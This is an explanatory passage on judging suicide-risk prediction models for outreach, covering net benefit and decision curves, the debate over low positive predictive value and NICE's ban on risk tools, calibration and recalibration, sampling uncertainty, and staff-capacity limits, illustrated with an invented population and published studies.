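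Net benefit and the Brier curve differ when results are compared across thresholds. Net benefit fixes the value of reaching a case at 1 and lets the cost of an unnecessary contact rise with the threshold. The Brier curve keeps the sum of the two at 2, so the value of reaching a case falls as the cost of an unnecessary contact rises. Millard and colleagues find that each assumption holds only in special circumstances. The Brier curve's assumption fits two kinds of outreach that work equally well but differ in cost. Net benefit's assumption fits when the more effective kind's extra cost exactly cancels its extra effect.

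Follow-up calls and cognitive behavioural therapy fit neither case. With the costs and effects from the primary care simulation, and an avoided attempt valued at $130,000, the threshold is 0.78% for calls and 1.70% for therapy. The invented model flags the same 1,000 people at both thresholds. Its net benefit per 100,000 people is 22.4 for calls and 13.2 for therapy. But therapy prevents more attempts, so reaching a case is worth about $60,800 with therapy and $21,800 with a call. The total gain is about $802,000 for therapy and $488,000 for calls. Comparing the heights of the curve at the two thresholds, or comparing reductions in Brier loss, would lead a health system to wrongly choose calls.

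Millard and colleagues also borrow a line from cost curves, which they call the upper envelope. For each threshold, they calculate the net benefit at every possible cutoff on the model's scores and plot the best result. The gap between the envelope and the ordinary curve is what recalibration alone could gain. If the invented model's predictions were all ten times too low, it would flag nobody at a threshold of 1%, and its net benefit would be zero. The upper envelope would still be at 20.2, so the health system would have reason to correct the scores before discarding the model. The cutoffs are chosen using the outcomes themselves, so with few events the envelope will tend to overstate the possible gain.

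## The argument that a low positive predictive value makes a model useless

Decision curve analysis can give a positive net benefit to a list on which 99 of every 100 people would never have had the event. Many suicide researchers think no such list should guide care, and several national guidelines take the same view. Their argument has four premises:

1. Almost everyone a model flags will never have the event.
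2. Contacting those people wastes effort or harms them.
3. Most events occur among people the model does not flag, and a low score may falsely reassure their clinicians.
4. Assessing each person's needs serves patients better than scoring their risk.

The critics conclude that health services should not use risk models to decide who gets care.

In the systematic review *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), Belsher and colleagues examined 64 models from 17 cohort studies with more than 14 million participants. Overall classification accuracy was 0.80 or higher for most models, but the PPV for suicide death was mostly 1% or less. Belsher and colleagues judged the models not ready for clinical use. Carter and colleagues had reached a similar view in 2017 about questionnaires, biological tests and statistical scales. They argued that clinicians who allocate treatment by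 risk category will treat many patients unnecessarily and deny treatment to many who need it.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, has adopted this conclusion for people who have self-harmed. *Self-harm* (2022) states, "Do not use risk assessment tools and scales to predict future suicide". It also rules out using them to predict further self-harm or to decide whom to treat or discharge, and it rules out sorting patients into low, medium and high risk. NICE wants mental health professionals to write a risk formulation instead, which explains how a person's risks fit with their circumstances, and to use it to shape the care plan.

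*Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2026) compares NICE's advice with other guidelines. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Psychiatrists gave the same advice in 2016, and NHS England extended NICE's advice to all mental health practitioners in England in 2025. The US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense took a middle position in 2024. They support screening with validated tools but regard the effect of prediction models on suicide and self-harm as unknown.

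People on both sides have a stake in the dispute. Gregory Carter chaired the Australian and New Zealand guideline, and Carter's co-author Nav Kapur chaired an earlier NICE guideline on self-harm. Fazel helped develop several of the models that the guidelines would rule out.

### Statins and other treatments offered at low risk

When a model has a low positive predictive value (PPV), almost everyone it flags will never have the event. Kessler and colleagues accept this for an outcome as rare as suicide, but argue that this does not settle whether to use the model. They point out that statins count as cost-effective for adults aged 40 to 75 with mildly raised cholesterol, although only about 0.75% of them would develop cardiovascular disease in a given year. The 2020 veterans' model, which predicted death, had a PPV of 1.2% over twelve months.

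Doctors accept similar odds with other preventive drugs. American guidelines recommend anticoagulants for people with atrial fibrillation once their risk of a stroke or other clot reaches about 2% a year, and osteoporosis drugs for people with low bone mass once their ten-year risk of a hip fracture reaches 3%, or roughly 0.3% a year.

Some critics treat a low PPV as an error rate. *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) states that suicide risk tools have a PPV below 5%, and so are "wrong over 95% of the time". By the same reasoning, a statin prescription would be wrong more than 99% of the time in any one year. A flag is only an estimate of risk, and these critics mistakenly read it as a forecast that the person will have the event.

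Carter and colleagues make a related mistake when they apply the clinical utility index, which multiplies sensitivity by PPV and grades anything below 0.49 as poor. Even a model with perfect sensitivity would need a PPV of at least 49% to avoid that grade. The index ignores what happens after a patient is flagged, so the risk rule for statins would score far below 0.49.

The comparison with statins must also account for how well the treatment works. Kessler and colleagues report that preventing one case takes nearly 500 person-years of statin treatment. At a risk of 0.75% a year, 3.75 cases would be expected in 500 person-years without treatment, so this figure implies that statins prevent a little over a quarter of cases. Randomised trials with more than 100,000 participants support an effect of roughly that size.

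If follow-up calls reduce attempts by 17%, staff would have to call about 590 people from the invented list of 5,000 to prevent one attempt, which is close to the figure for statins. But given the trials' confidence interval, the true number could be from about 345 to 3,300.

The evidence for outreach is not yet as strong as the evidence for statins. Kessler and colleagues write that they cannot know whether the programme they had in mind, intensive case management after psychiatric discharge, would reduce suicides or be cost-effective compared with existing care. Their comparison with statins shows that a yearly risk near 1% can justify a cheap and effective treatment, but it doesn't show that a telephone call is cheap and effective.

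Consent also differs, because a patient usually discusses a statin with a doctor and can decline it, but may get a call about suicide risk without having asked for one.

### Whether contact wastes effort or does harm

The objection that contact harms people is strongest when the flag leads to coercion. Kessler and colleagues quote critics who fear "excessive intrusion or coercion" for many patients who would never die by suicide. That is a good reason not to admit people to hospital based on a score, but a much weaker reason not to call them or send a letter.

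Carter and colleagues write that involuntary admission would need a very high PPV, because it is intrusive, expensive and of unclear benefit, and can damage a person's employment and health insurance. They add that a brief community therapy that is effective and unlikely to do harm might need a lower one. Yet they conclude that no instrument is accurate enough to allocate treatment, without naming the treatment or the PPV it would need. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, follow-up calls in primary care needed a PPV of about 0.8%.

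An unnecessary contact may also do some good. Kessler and colleagues note that patients at high risk of suicide are at higher risk of other violent or accidental deaths, disabling injuries and readmission, and outreach might reduce these too. Nobody has measured how much, so these possible benefits are a reason to do the fuller analysis but shouldn't be counted before it is done.

One alternative that Carter and colleagues propose is to offer effective therapy to everyone a hospital treats for self-harm. In decision curve analysis, this is the policy of contacting everyone, and its PPV is the base rate. About 16.3% of these patients harm themselves again within a year, so about 84% would receive therapy they did not need to prevent a repeat in that time. Anyone who accepts this policy cannot also object to a model merely because most of the people it flags will not have the event.

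The policy may still be right. With Carter and colleagues' most favourable figures for statistical scales (a sensitivity of 84% and a likelihood ratio of 3.3) and a base rate of 16.3%, the scale's PPV would be 39%, but the patients it left out would still have a 4% risk of repeating self-harm. The next table compares the two policies at the 1.7% threshold for therapy from the primary care simulation, and at an invented threshold of 10% for a much more expensive intervention.

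| Policy after hospital-treated self-harm | Net benefit per 100 patients, t = 1.7% | Net benefit per 100 patients, t = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Offer treatment to everyone | 14.9 | 7.0 |
| Offer treatment to those the scale flags | 13.3 | 11.3 |

At a threshold of 1.7%, treating everyone is better than treating only the high scorers, because even the low scorers' risk is well above the threshold. That threshold was derived for suicide attempts and could be higher for repeat self-harm, which may be less dangerous, but the critics' policy of treating everyone remains better until the threshold reaches 4%. Their case depends on a high base rate and a cheap enough therapy, not on the scale's PPV.

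The same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion in primary care. There the yearly risk of an attempt is about 0.2%, far below the threshold for therapy or for calls, so offering either to every patient would not be worthwhile. Health services must then offer nothing extra or find a way to select patients.

### What happens to people with low scores

Most events occur among people the model does not flag. In the invented population, 150 of the 200 future cases are below the 0.5% cutoff. The model does not help these people, but they are no worse off than they would be without it, provided they still get the same care.

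Net benefit is accurate only if a low score does not reduce the care a person gets. The formula gives a missed case a value of zero, the same as contacting no one, so it leaves out any harm from reduced care. Calls to the 5,000 flagged people would prevent about 8.5 of the 50 attempts expected among them. If clinicians became less attentive to everyone else, and attempts in that group rose by about 6%, the extra attempts would cancel the gain.

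In NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022), committee members describe tools that let services withhold care, and treatments that people who self-harm could get only if they were rated as high risk. Seyedsalehi and Fazel agree that denial of care is a serious concern. But clinicians also turn patients away on their own judgement, and no study has compared how often patients are denied care with and without a tool.

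NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* reports that four in five mental health patients who die by suicide were rated low or no risk at their last contact. These ratings came from ordinary practice, so false reassurance already occurs without statistical models. Whether the ratings were uninformative depends on how many other patients were also rated low or no risk. If staff had rated 95% of all patients that way, the remaining 5% would have accounted for a fifth of the deaths, nearly the same share as in the 2020 veterans' model, where the top 5% accounted for 22.4%.

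NHS England also objects that suicidal impulses can change within minutes, which makes a fixed label misleading. This is a good argument against writing "low risk" in a patient's notes and leaving it there. It is a weaker argument against an estimate of risk over a month or a year that the health system recalculates regularly, because such an estimate does not predict when a crisis will come. The objection applies equally to a clinician's assessment on the day of an appointment.

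Health systems can largely avoid this harm if they use flags to add care but never use low scores to take it away. NICE bans using tools to decide who is offered treatment, with no exception for this arrangement.

### Needs assessment and clinicians' judgement

The claim that assessing needs works better than scoring risk requires a comparison between the two, and NICE did not find one. Its reviewers looked for studies that tested the effect of risk assessment on repeat self-harm, suicide and patients' satisfaction. They found none that met their criteria, so they included two British studies that did not.

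One study covered 7,612 people who came to four hospitals in Manchester and Salford, and compared risk assessments by emergency department staff with those by mental health staff. The other covered 3,491 hospital presentations and compared mental health nurses with psychiatrists. Neither study found one profession better overall at identifying repeat self-harm. Neither compared using a tool with using none, or scoring with needs assessment, so the committee wrote most of its recommendations from its own experience.

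Seyedsalehi and Fazel criticise NICE for leaving out the many studies of models' predictive accuracy. In one respect NICE was right to ask instead whether models benefit patients, because accuracy alone cannot show this, as Seyedsalehi and Fazel themselves argue. But a lack of evidence supports advice to wait for trials, and NICE issued a ban. The committee also decided against recommending research because it thought new evidence was unlikely to change practice. The US guideline group considered the same gap in the evidence and made prediction models a research priority.

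There is a reasonable amount of evidence on clinicians' own predictions, and it is mostly discouraging. Kessler and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 13 studies of suicide in the year after psychiatric discharge, in which clinicians' judgement did little better than several facts from the patient's history, each used alone. In another meta-analysis, of seven studies, clinicians' assessments after hospital treatment for suicidal behaviour were only weakly associated with later suicide. For many other clinical outcomes, statistical models predict better than unaided judgement, although the advantage varies with the setting and the decision.

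Corke and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, so this does not prove that models are better here. But models' low PPV is not a reason to treat clinicians' judgement as the safe default, because clinicians' predictions also have a low PPV.

Supporters of needs assessment could reply that it does not depend on prediction. This is an advantage, because a clinician who finds untreated depression, debt or a stock of tablets at home can act on it whatever the person's risk. Kessler and colleagues caution that the variables in their model may mark risk without causing it, so a high score may not show a clinician what to change. But they add that clinicians still have to judge who needs services most, and that perceived risk affects that decision whether or not anyone calculates it.

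A service can use both a risk score and a full assessment. After self-harm, a patient is already with someone who can carry out a full assessment, so a score adds little. A health system with 100,000 patients cannot give each of them a psychosocial assessment, but a model might help it choose whom to assess. The University of Manchester, whose researchers have tested several scales, says in *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* that its findings support guidance against using such scales "alone". That wording leaves more room for combining a scale with an assessment than NICE's does.

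### How good the models are, and what they can justify

A general defence of risk models also requires the models to be sound. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Fazel and three others reviewed 167 models from 82 articles. Researchers had tested only 14 (8%) on patients from outside the original study, and only 28 (17%) were available in a form others could use. The reviewers rated every development study, and all but two of the 29 external tests, at high risk of bias.

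The median AUC was 0.81 in the external tests, similar to that of models in other areas of medicine, so the reviewers conclude that pessimism about predicting suicide lacks evidence. But nearly all the AUCs come from studies they rated as likely to be biased, which weakens this conclusion. Belsher and colleagues were less critical of this literature and called the quality of the 17 studies they reviewed generally high.

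Defenders want critics to use net benefit, but developers had calculated it for only seven of the 167 models. In both of the studies that reported it, the researchers mistakenly used the decision curve to choose the threshold. Defenders therefore cannot yet use net benefit to answer criticism of most published suicide models.

A low PPV does rule out some uses. With the invented figures, the threshold for involuntary admission is about 15%, but even the invented model's highest-risk group has a risk of only 3%. A low PPV also rules out any other intervention whose cost or harm puts its threshold above the risks that current models can identify.

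A model with a positive net benefit still won't help patients if nothing effective follows the flag. If calls do not prevent attempts, the right policy is to call no one, but a decision curve would not show this because its thresholds already assume that calls have an effect. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) also argue that a model is useful only if it leads to an effective intervention, and they knew of no study that had measured a suicide model's impact on patients. By 2026, a randomised trial was under way in three US health systems.

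Kessler and colleagues point out that even an effective intervention may not help most where the risk is highest. Suppose calls cut the risk by 17% for people at 0.5%, but by only 2% for people at 3%, perhaps because the second group already has every available service. Calling 10,000 people would then prevent 8.5 attempts in the lower-risk group and 6 in the higher-risk group. Even a perfectly calibrated risk model would rank these people in the wrong order for deciding whom to call. Kessler and colleagues propose a second kind of model, which would predict how much a particular treatment will help a particular patient, and they planned to build one as part of a trial of case management.

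## Calibration errors and small numbers of events

So far the invented model has been perfectly calibrated, and its net benefits have been exact. Real models give probabilities that are too high or too low, and researchers must estimate their net benefit from a limited number of events.

If the invented model's predictions were all twice as high as they should be, its AUC would stay at 0.60, because AUC depends only on ranking. But at a threshold of 0.3% the model would flag all 100,000 people, because the lowest prediction would rise from 0.16% to 0.32%. Its net benefit would fall from +35.1 to −100.3 per 100,000. If the predictions were half as high as they should be, the model would flag only the top 1,000 people, and its net benefit would be +27.1 per 100,000.

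When predictions are doubled, a cutoff of 0.3% selects everyone whose original prediction was at least 0.15%, but each unnecessary contact has the same weight in the net benefit as before. The table gives net benefits per 100,000 people at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Correct predictions | Doubled | Halved | Better policy without a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100.1 | 100.1 | 45.0 | 100.1 (contact everyone) |
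| 0.3% | 35.1 | −100.3 | 27.1 | 0 (contact no one) |
| 2% | 10.2 | 10.2 | 0 | 0 (contact no one) |
| 5% | 0 | −21.1 | 0 | 0 (contact no one) |

At a risk threshold of 0.1%, which is below the base rate, underestimating risk makes the model worse than contacting everyone. At thresholds of 0.3% and 5%, which are above the base rate, overestimating risk makes it worse than contacting no one.

### Why the direction of the error matters

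If a model overestimates risk, the contact list includes people whose true risk is below the threshold. This can pull the list's PPV below the threshold, which makes using the list worse than contacting no one. If the model underestimates risk, the list leaves out people whose true risk is above the threshold. The event rate among people not on the list can then exceed the threshold, in which case contacting everyone would be better.

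Neither can happen, on average, if the model is moderately calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match the event rates among the people who receive them. Everyone flagged then belongs to a group with an event rate at or above the threshold, and everyone else belongs to a group with a rate below it. Hoessly also shows that moderate calibration isn't necessary, because a wrong probability doesn't lower net benefit if it is on the correct side of the threshold. At a threshold of 0.3%, the invented model would flag the same 5,000 people even if every prediction were 40% too low or 80% too high.

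Hoessly splits net benefit into the amount the predictions imply and a correction for their error. With the doubled predictions at 0.3%, the first part is +100.3 per 100,000 and the second is −200.6. A manager who assumed the predictions were correct would expect the miscalibrated model to be almost three times as useful as the calibrated one.

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, studied these errors in simulations of 500,000 patients each, with event rates of 1%, 20% and 70% and AUCs from 0.57 to 0.998. They calculated each patient's true risk and then distorted the risks, making them all too high, all too low, too extreme (as in an overfitted model) or too close to the average. These distortions always reduced net benefit but never changed the AUC.

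Overestimation made some models worse than treating no one at thresholds above the event rate, and underestimation made some worse than treating everyone at thresholds below it. Predicted risks that were too extreme could cause both problems. Predicted risks that were too close to the average never made a model worse than treating everyone or no one. The loss of net benefit was smaller for models with higher AUCs and at thresholds close to the event rate.

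The same thing happens in real data. Van Calster and Vickers cite a heart disease score that overestimated risk among British general practice patients. Within ten years, 6.6% of the women and 8.7% of the men developed cardiovascular disease. At thresholds of around 20% and higher, using the score was worse than treating no one.

Overestimating risk is the more dangerous error for suicide prevention, because most outreach that takes a clinician's time has a threshold above the base rate. Underestimation can eliminate the model's benefit but can't make the model worse than contacting no one, provided a higher score still means a higher true risk. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, advise checking calibration even when a model beats both contacting everyone and contacting no one, because correcting it could add a lot of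 net benefit.

### How rare events lead to miscalibration

Researchers with few cases often train a model on all of them but only a sample of the non-cases. If a team kept all 200 cases in the invented population and 800 of the 99,800 non-cases, cases would make up 20% of the training data instead of 0.2%. The model's predicted odds would be about 125 times too high, because the team kept only about one in 125 non-cases. The predicted risk would be 79% instead of 3% in the top group, and 16% instead of 0.16% in the lowest group.

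*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, reports an error of this kind. After oversampling, the observed number of events was only 5.4% of the predicted number. Correcting the average brought this ratio to 1.00, but its confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 2.00. The corrected predictions could therefore still be twice or half what they should be, the same size of error as in the table above.

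The base rate can also change after researchers build a model. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* (Coley, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the rate of suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit in seven US health systems fell from 24 per 100,000 visits in 2009–2014 to 19 in 2015–2017. A model that still predicted the earlier rate would overestimate risk by about a quarter on average.

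The meaning of a predictor can change too. The share of visits by patients with a depression questionnaire recorded in the past year rose from 13.5% to 43.3%. In the early years, clinicians mostly gave the questionnaire to patients with more severe symptoms, so having one on record was itself a sign of risk. Some of the health systems later recommended the questionnaire at every visit, and having one on record became a much weaker sign.

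Predictions that are right on average across several places can be badly wrong in one of them. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, reanalysed a British model that predicts whether hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. Across eight regions, its average prediction was one percentage point too high. In a new region, its average prediction could plausibly be anywhere from 25 points too high to 24 points too low. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that a model built on one US health survey overestimated risk in a second survey, and that its net benefit turned negative at thresholds above about 18%.

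Medical coding can introduce errors that come from how events are recorded, not from the patients themselves. Reviewers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center checked patient records and confirmed 58% of the suicide attempts coded under ICD-9, but more than 90% of those coded under its replacement, ICD-10-CM. A model trained on unchecked ICD-9 codes would have learned to predict many events that were not suicide attempts.

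### Recalibrating the Vanderbilt model

The Vanderbilt team avoided that problem by training its model on attempts that reviewers had confirmed, but it oversampled cases. The training data had 3,250 cases and 12,695 people with no history of an attempt, so about a fifth were cases. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues then ran the model on live hospital records from June 2019 to April 2020 (*Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, 2021). It calculated a 30-day risk of a suicide attempt whenever a patient registered for an inpatient stay, an emergency visit or day surgery. Clinicians did not see the scores, so the scores could not affect patients' outcomes.

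The model made 115,905 predictions for 77,973 patients, and 129 attempts followed, a rate of about 0.11% per prediction. The AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.90 in the research data. The team had expected poor calibration, and a statistical test confirmed it in the first five months (z = −3.1, where values beyond about ±2 indicate miscalibration).

To correct the scores, the researchers used logistic recalibration, which fits a line on the log-odds scale:

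log odds of corrected risk = a + b × log odds of original prediction

The intercept, a, moves all the predictions up or down, and the slope, b, spreads them out or pulls them together. For the oversampled version of the invented model, the right correction would be b = 1 and a = −4.83, which divides the odds by 125. Walsh and colleagues estimated a and b from the first five months and applied them to the next five, in which the test no longer detected miscalibration (z = 1.1).

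The model also exaggerated differences in risk. Over the whole study, the calibration slope for suicide attempts was 0.19 and the intercept was −5.49. With these values, the formula converts a prediction of 10% to about 0.27% and a prediction of 1% to about 0.17%, so a tenfold difference in predicted risk corresponded to less than a twofold difference in actual risk.

A model with calibration errors this large can do harm if it is not corrected. At sites without universal suicide screening, the 6,517 visits with the highest scores had predicted risks of 2% to 24%, but an attempt followed only 29 of them (0.4%). These scores appear to be uncorrected, since they are far too high for the number of attempts. A hospital with a 2% threshold would accept 49 unnecessary contacts per case reached. If it acted on these scores, it would make 224 unnecessary contacts per case reached, which is much worse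 than contacting no one.

The later result is encouraging but doesn't prove that the recalibrated model was accurate, because a test based on a few dozen attempts can miss sizeable errors. A common rule of thumb is that checking calibration requires at least 200 events, which means 100,000 patients at a base rate of 0.2%.

Recalibration also can't improve a model's ranking of patients. In Vanderbilt's psychiatric hospital the AUC for attempts was only 0.54, and correcting the probabilities would give almost everyone the same predicted risk. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) derives bounds that help show whether recalibration is enough or a model needs further training. The bounds depend partly on how much true risk varies among people with the same score, which recalibration can't detect.

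Calibration matters most near the threshold. *A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation* reports that predicted and observed risks agreed from 0% to 3% after recalibration. But its chosen cutoff assumes that the harm of an unnecessary alert is 0.09 times the benefit of finding a case. This implies a threshold of about 8%, which is outside the range where the agreement was good.

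Recalibration gets harder once outreach begins. If calls prevent some attempts, the event rate among flagged people falls, and a routine update would lower their scores as though they had never been at high risk.

### Sampling error in net benefit

Even a perfectly calibrated model can look good or bad by chance. Net benefit is an average over patients. At a threshold of 0.3%, each flagged case contributes 1, each flagged non-case contributes −0.003, and everyone else contributes 0. When events are rare, the standard error of this average is approximately:

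standard error ≈ √(TP + FP × w²) / n, where w = t/(1 − t)

If a validation study of 100,000 patients found the counts in the invented example, TP would be 50 and FP 4,950. FP × w² is only 0.04, so the standard error is about √50 / 100,000, or 7 per 100,000. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 35 ± 1.96 × 7, or 21 to 49 per 100,000.

With 10,000 patients and the same proportions, there would be 5 flagged cases. The standard error would be √5 / 10,000, or 22 per 100,000, and the interval would be 35 ± 44, or −9 to +79. This interval includes zero, the net benefit of contacting no one.

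These are approximations because the formula assumes that chance errors follow a normal curve, which is crude with five flagged cases. If the number of flagged cases is treated as a random count with an average of five, about 4% of studies of this size would find the model worse than contacting no one, even though it is perfectly calibrated and actually better. A dip below zero on a decision curve therefore doesn't prove miscalibration.

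The number of flagged cases determines how precise the estimate is, so estimates from a very large database can still be imprecise. Coley and colleagues validated their model on 3.75 million visits, but only 710 of them were followed by a suicide, and the confidence interval for the AUC ran from 0.77 to 0.85. The same suicide could be counted after several of a person's visits, so there were fewer than 710 deaths.

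### Should a decision curve need statistical significance?

Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit*, argue that statistical significance is the wrong standard. Their example is a statistician who must choose between two buses to catch a train. The first has reached the station on time in 70% of past trips and the second in 67%. The difference is not significant (p = 0.6), but the statistician has to take one and should take the first. A doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy is in the same position, because the patient needs a decision.

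Vickers and colleagues then imagine a study of 600 men in which a well-calibrated prostate cancer model would avoid 9 biopsies per 100 men at a threshold of 10%. The advantage over biopsying everyone is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). Reaching significance reliably would take four or five times as many men at that threshold and about 12,000 men at a threshold of 7.5%. At 5%, even 250,000 would probably not be enough. Requiring significance would therefore delay models that are probably helpful. They would use the model now and collect more data because of the uncertainty.

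The counterargument is strongest where the current policy is to contact no one, as in most suicide outreach. Kerr and colleagues say confidence intervals matter more in that case, in the editorial that Vickers and colleagues answer. In *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA*, Cruz and Korthauer (2023) explain that someone might wait because replacing established practice too early can impose irrecoverable costs on patients and health systems. They don't take a side on how cautious decision-makers should be.

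A health system planning an outreach programme has more freedom to wait than a doctor with a patient in the room, so the bus example doesn't fit it perfectly. But waiting is also a choice, and it leaves some cases unreached. Checking whether the interval includes zero doesn't show whether waiting or acting now would do more harm.

### The probability that a model is useful and the value of more data

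One alternative to a significance test is P(useful), the probability that the model has a higher net benefit than both simple policies. For the study of 10,000 patients, the normal approximation gives about 94%, and treating the five flagged cases as a random count gives about 98%. Both values are far more favourable to the model than an interval that includes zero suggests.

This probability doesn't say how much a wrong decision would cost. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) does, by estimating how much net benefit a health system would gain, on average, if it knew for certain which policy was best. Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, calculate it by simulation:

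1. Draw a new sample of patients, with replacement, from the validation data.
2. Calculate the net benefit of the model and of both simple policies in that sample.
3. If a simple policy wins, record how much better it is than the model. If the model wins, record zero.
4. Repeat thousands of times and average the recorded amounts.

(This version applies when the model had the highest net benefit in the original data.)

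They applied it to a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, using 500 patients and a threshold of 2%. The model's net benefit was 0.0020 higher than that of treating everyone, with a confidence interval from −0.0050 to +0.0055. The model had the highest net benefit in 75.9% of the samples, and the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) was 0.0005. Over the roughly 800,000 heart attacks in the US each year, that EVPI is equivalent to missing 400 people who needed treatment, or treating 19,600 people unnecessarily. They concluded that another validation study would be worth its cost.

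For the invented model and the study of 10,000 patients, the normal approximation gives an EVPI of about 0.6 cases per 100,000 people, and the calculation based on random counts gives less than 0.1. Waiting a year for better data would give up an expected 35 cases per 100,000. On those figures the health system should start the outreach, unless its set-up costs are large. The EVPI figures account only for chance in the validation sample, not for the possibility that the model is miscalibrated where staff will use it or that the calls don't work.

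A related measure, the expected value of sample information, estimates the gain from a study of a particular size (*The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, 2024). Sadatsafavi and colleagues used it in 2025 to plan a study of the COVID-19 model. At a threshold of 20%, they needed 306 patients for a 90% chance of identifying the best policy, but 1,181 to estimate the calibration slope precisely. Increasing the study from 522 to 1,181 patients raised the expected gain by only 8.8%. About 43% of the COVID-19 patients deteriorated, so a study of suicide attempts would need far more people to observe as many events.

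Small numbers of events also affect the choice of statistical method. Confidence intervals are usually calculated by resampling the validation patients. Cruz and Korthauer show that at thresholds close to the highest prediction, where the model flags almost nobody, these intervals shrink to zero width, which looks like certainty. Their Bayesian method avoids this by combining the data with prior assumptions about the base rate, sensitivity and specificity. Its default prior is equivalent to adding one case and one non-case to the data. With 2 events among 1,000 patients, that would raise the estimated base rate from 0.2% to 0.3%, so analysts should choose a more realistic prior for rare events.

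All of these methods treat the model as fixed, although it would have come out differently if its developers had happened to have other patients. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, add this source of uncertainty:

total variance = variance due to the model + variance due to the validation sample

They estimate the first part by generating many versions of the model that are compatible with its development data and measuring how much performance varies between them. In their case study, differences between versions accounted for 12% of the variance in the Brier score and 78% of the variance in the calibration slope. Developing the model again on more data would therefore reduce the uncertainty about the slope more than validating the same model on more patients, which would have little effect. For a health system that has already settled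 on a model, only the second part of the variance, which comes from the validation sample, matters.

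## When staff can contact only some of the people flagged

The net benefits calculated so far assume that staff contact everyone the model flags, as does a standard decision curve at every threshold. This assumption does little harm when the intervention is a pill such as a statin, which health systems have plenty of capacity to prescribe, according to an explainer from Stanford. But calls about suicide risk need trained staff, who may run out of hours long before they have called everyone flagged.

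Suppose the health system in the invented example can make only 2,000 calls a year. The table gives net benefits per 100,000 people.

| Threshold | Call everyone flagged | 2,000 calls, highest risk first | 2,000 calls, picked at random from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100.1 | 33.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.2% | 40.1 | 31.1 | 16.0 |
| 0.3% | 35.1 | 29.1 | 14.0 |
| 0.5% | 25.1 | 25.1 | 10.1 |
| 1% | 20.2 | 20.2 | 20.2 |

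At a threshold of 0.3%, calling people in order of risk keeps 83% of the net benefit with 40% of the calls, because the first 1,000 calls go to the people with a 3% risk. Making the same number of calls at random keeps only 40% of the net benefit, and working through the list alphabetically is in effect calling at random.

The shortage matters most at low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.1%, the model flags everyone, so with unlimited staff it is no better than contacting everyone. If staff can make only 2,000 calls, calling people at random gives a net benefit of 2.0, while calling the 2,000 people the model ranks highest gives 33.0. A staff shortage can therefore make the model more valuable, even though it reduces the benefit of outreach overall.

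Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the net benefit achievable with limited resources the "realized net benefit" and give formulae for calculating it before anyone uses the model in care. Their four case studies concern a hypothetical model for admission to intensive care. With an absolute constraint, such as only three available beds, the realized net benefit falls. With a relative constraint, the hospital can recover some of the loss by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk, but each false positive in a converted bed carries a higher penalty.

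The limit on calls would be a relative constraint if staff could exceed it by working overtime. If overtime raised the threshold from 0.3% to 0.4%, calling the remaining 3,000 people on the list would add about 3.0 to the net benefit, half of the 6.0 lost to the shortage. If it raised the threshold to 0.6%, the extra calls would not be worth making, because those people's risk is 0.5%.

Singh and colleagues also found that the constraint changes the best strategy for allocating beds. The same can happen with calls if flags arrive one at a time, so staff can't rank them by risk. Calling the first 2,000 people flagged at a cutoff of 0.5% would be like picking at random from everyone flagged, with a net benefit of 14.0. Raising the cutoff to 3% would flag only 1,000 people and leave half the calls unused, but it would increase the net benefit to 27.1.

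### Reading the threshold behind a capacity rule

The cutoff should be the threshold probability, which comes from costs and benefits, unless staff can't contact everyone above it. In that case, the number of people they can contact determines the cutoff. Coley and colleagues report that health system leaders weigh accuracy, capacity and the intervention's effectiveness when choosing a cutoff. The candidate cutoffs in their paper are all percentiles, from the top 1% of visits to the top 25%.

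A percentile rule still implies a threshold, which is the risk of the last person to make the list. Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023) provide enough detail to estimate it in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*. They used 25.8 million mental health visits in seven US health systems to compare models that predict suicide attempts. The table shows how many visits were followed by an attempt within 90 days, by the visit's rank on the simplest model's scores.

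| Rank of predicted risk | Visits to mental health specialists | Mental health visits to general medical providers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 10.44% | 6.96% |
| Next 4% | 4.27% | 2.09% |
| Next 5% | 1.96% | 0.97% |
| Next 15% | 0.95% | 0.37% |
| Next 25% | 0.35% | 0.16% |
| Bottom half | 0.10% | 0.07% |

If staff contact the top 5% of specialist visits by risk, the lowest-risk visit on their list has a risk between 1.96% and 4.27%. Using that risk as the threshold treats reaching one case as worth 22 to 50 unnecessary contacts. In general medical care, the same rule implies a threshold between 0.97% and 2.09%, or 47 to 102 unnecessary contacts per case. A team serving both would reach more cases with the same number of contacts if it used a single risk cutoff instead of the top 5% of each.

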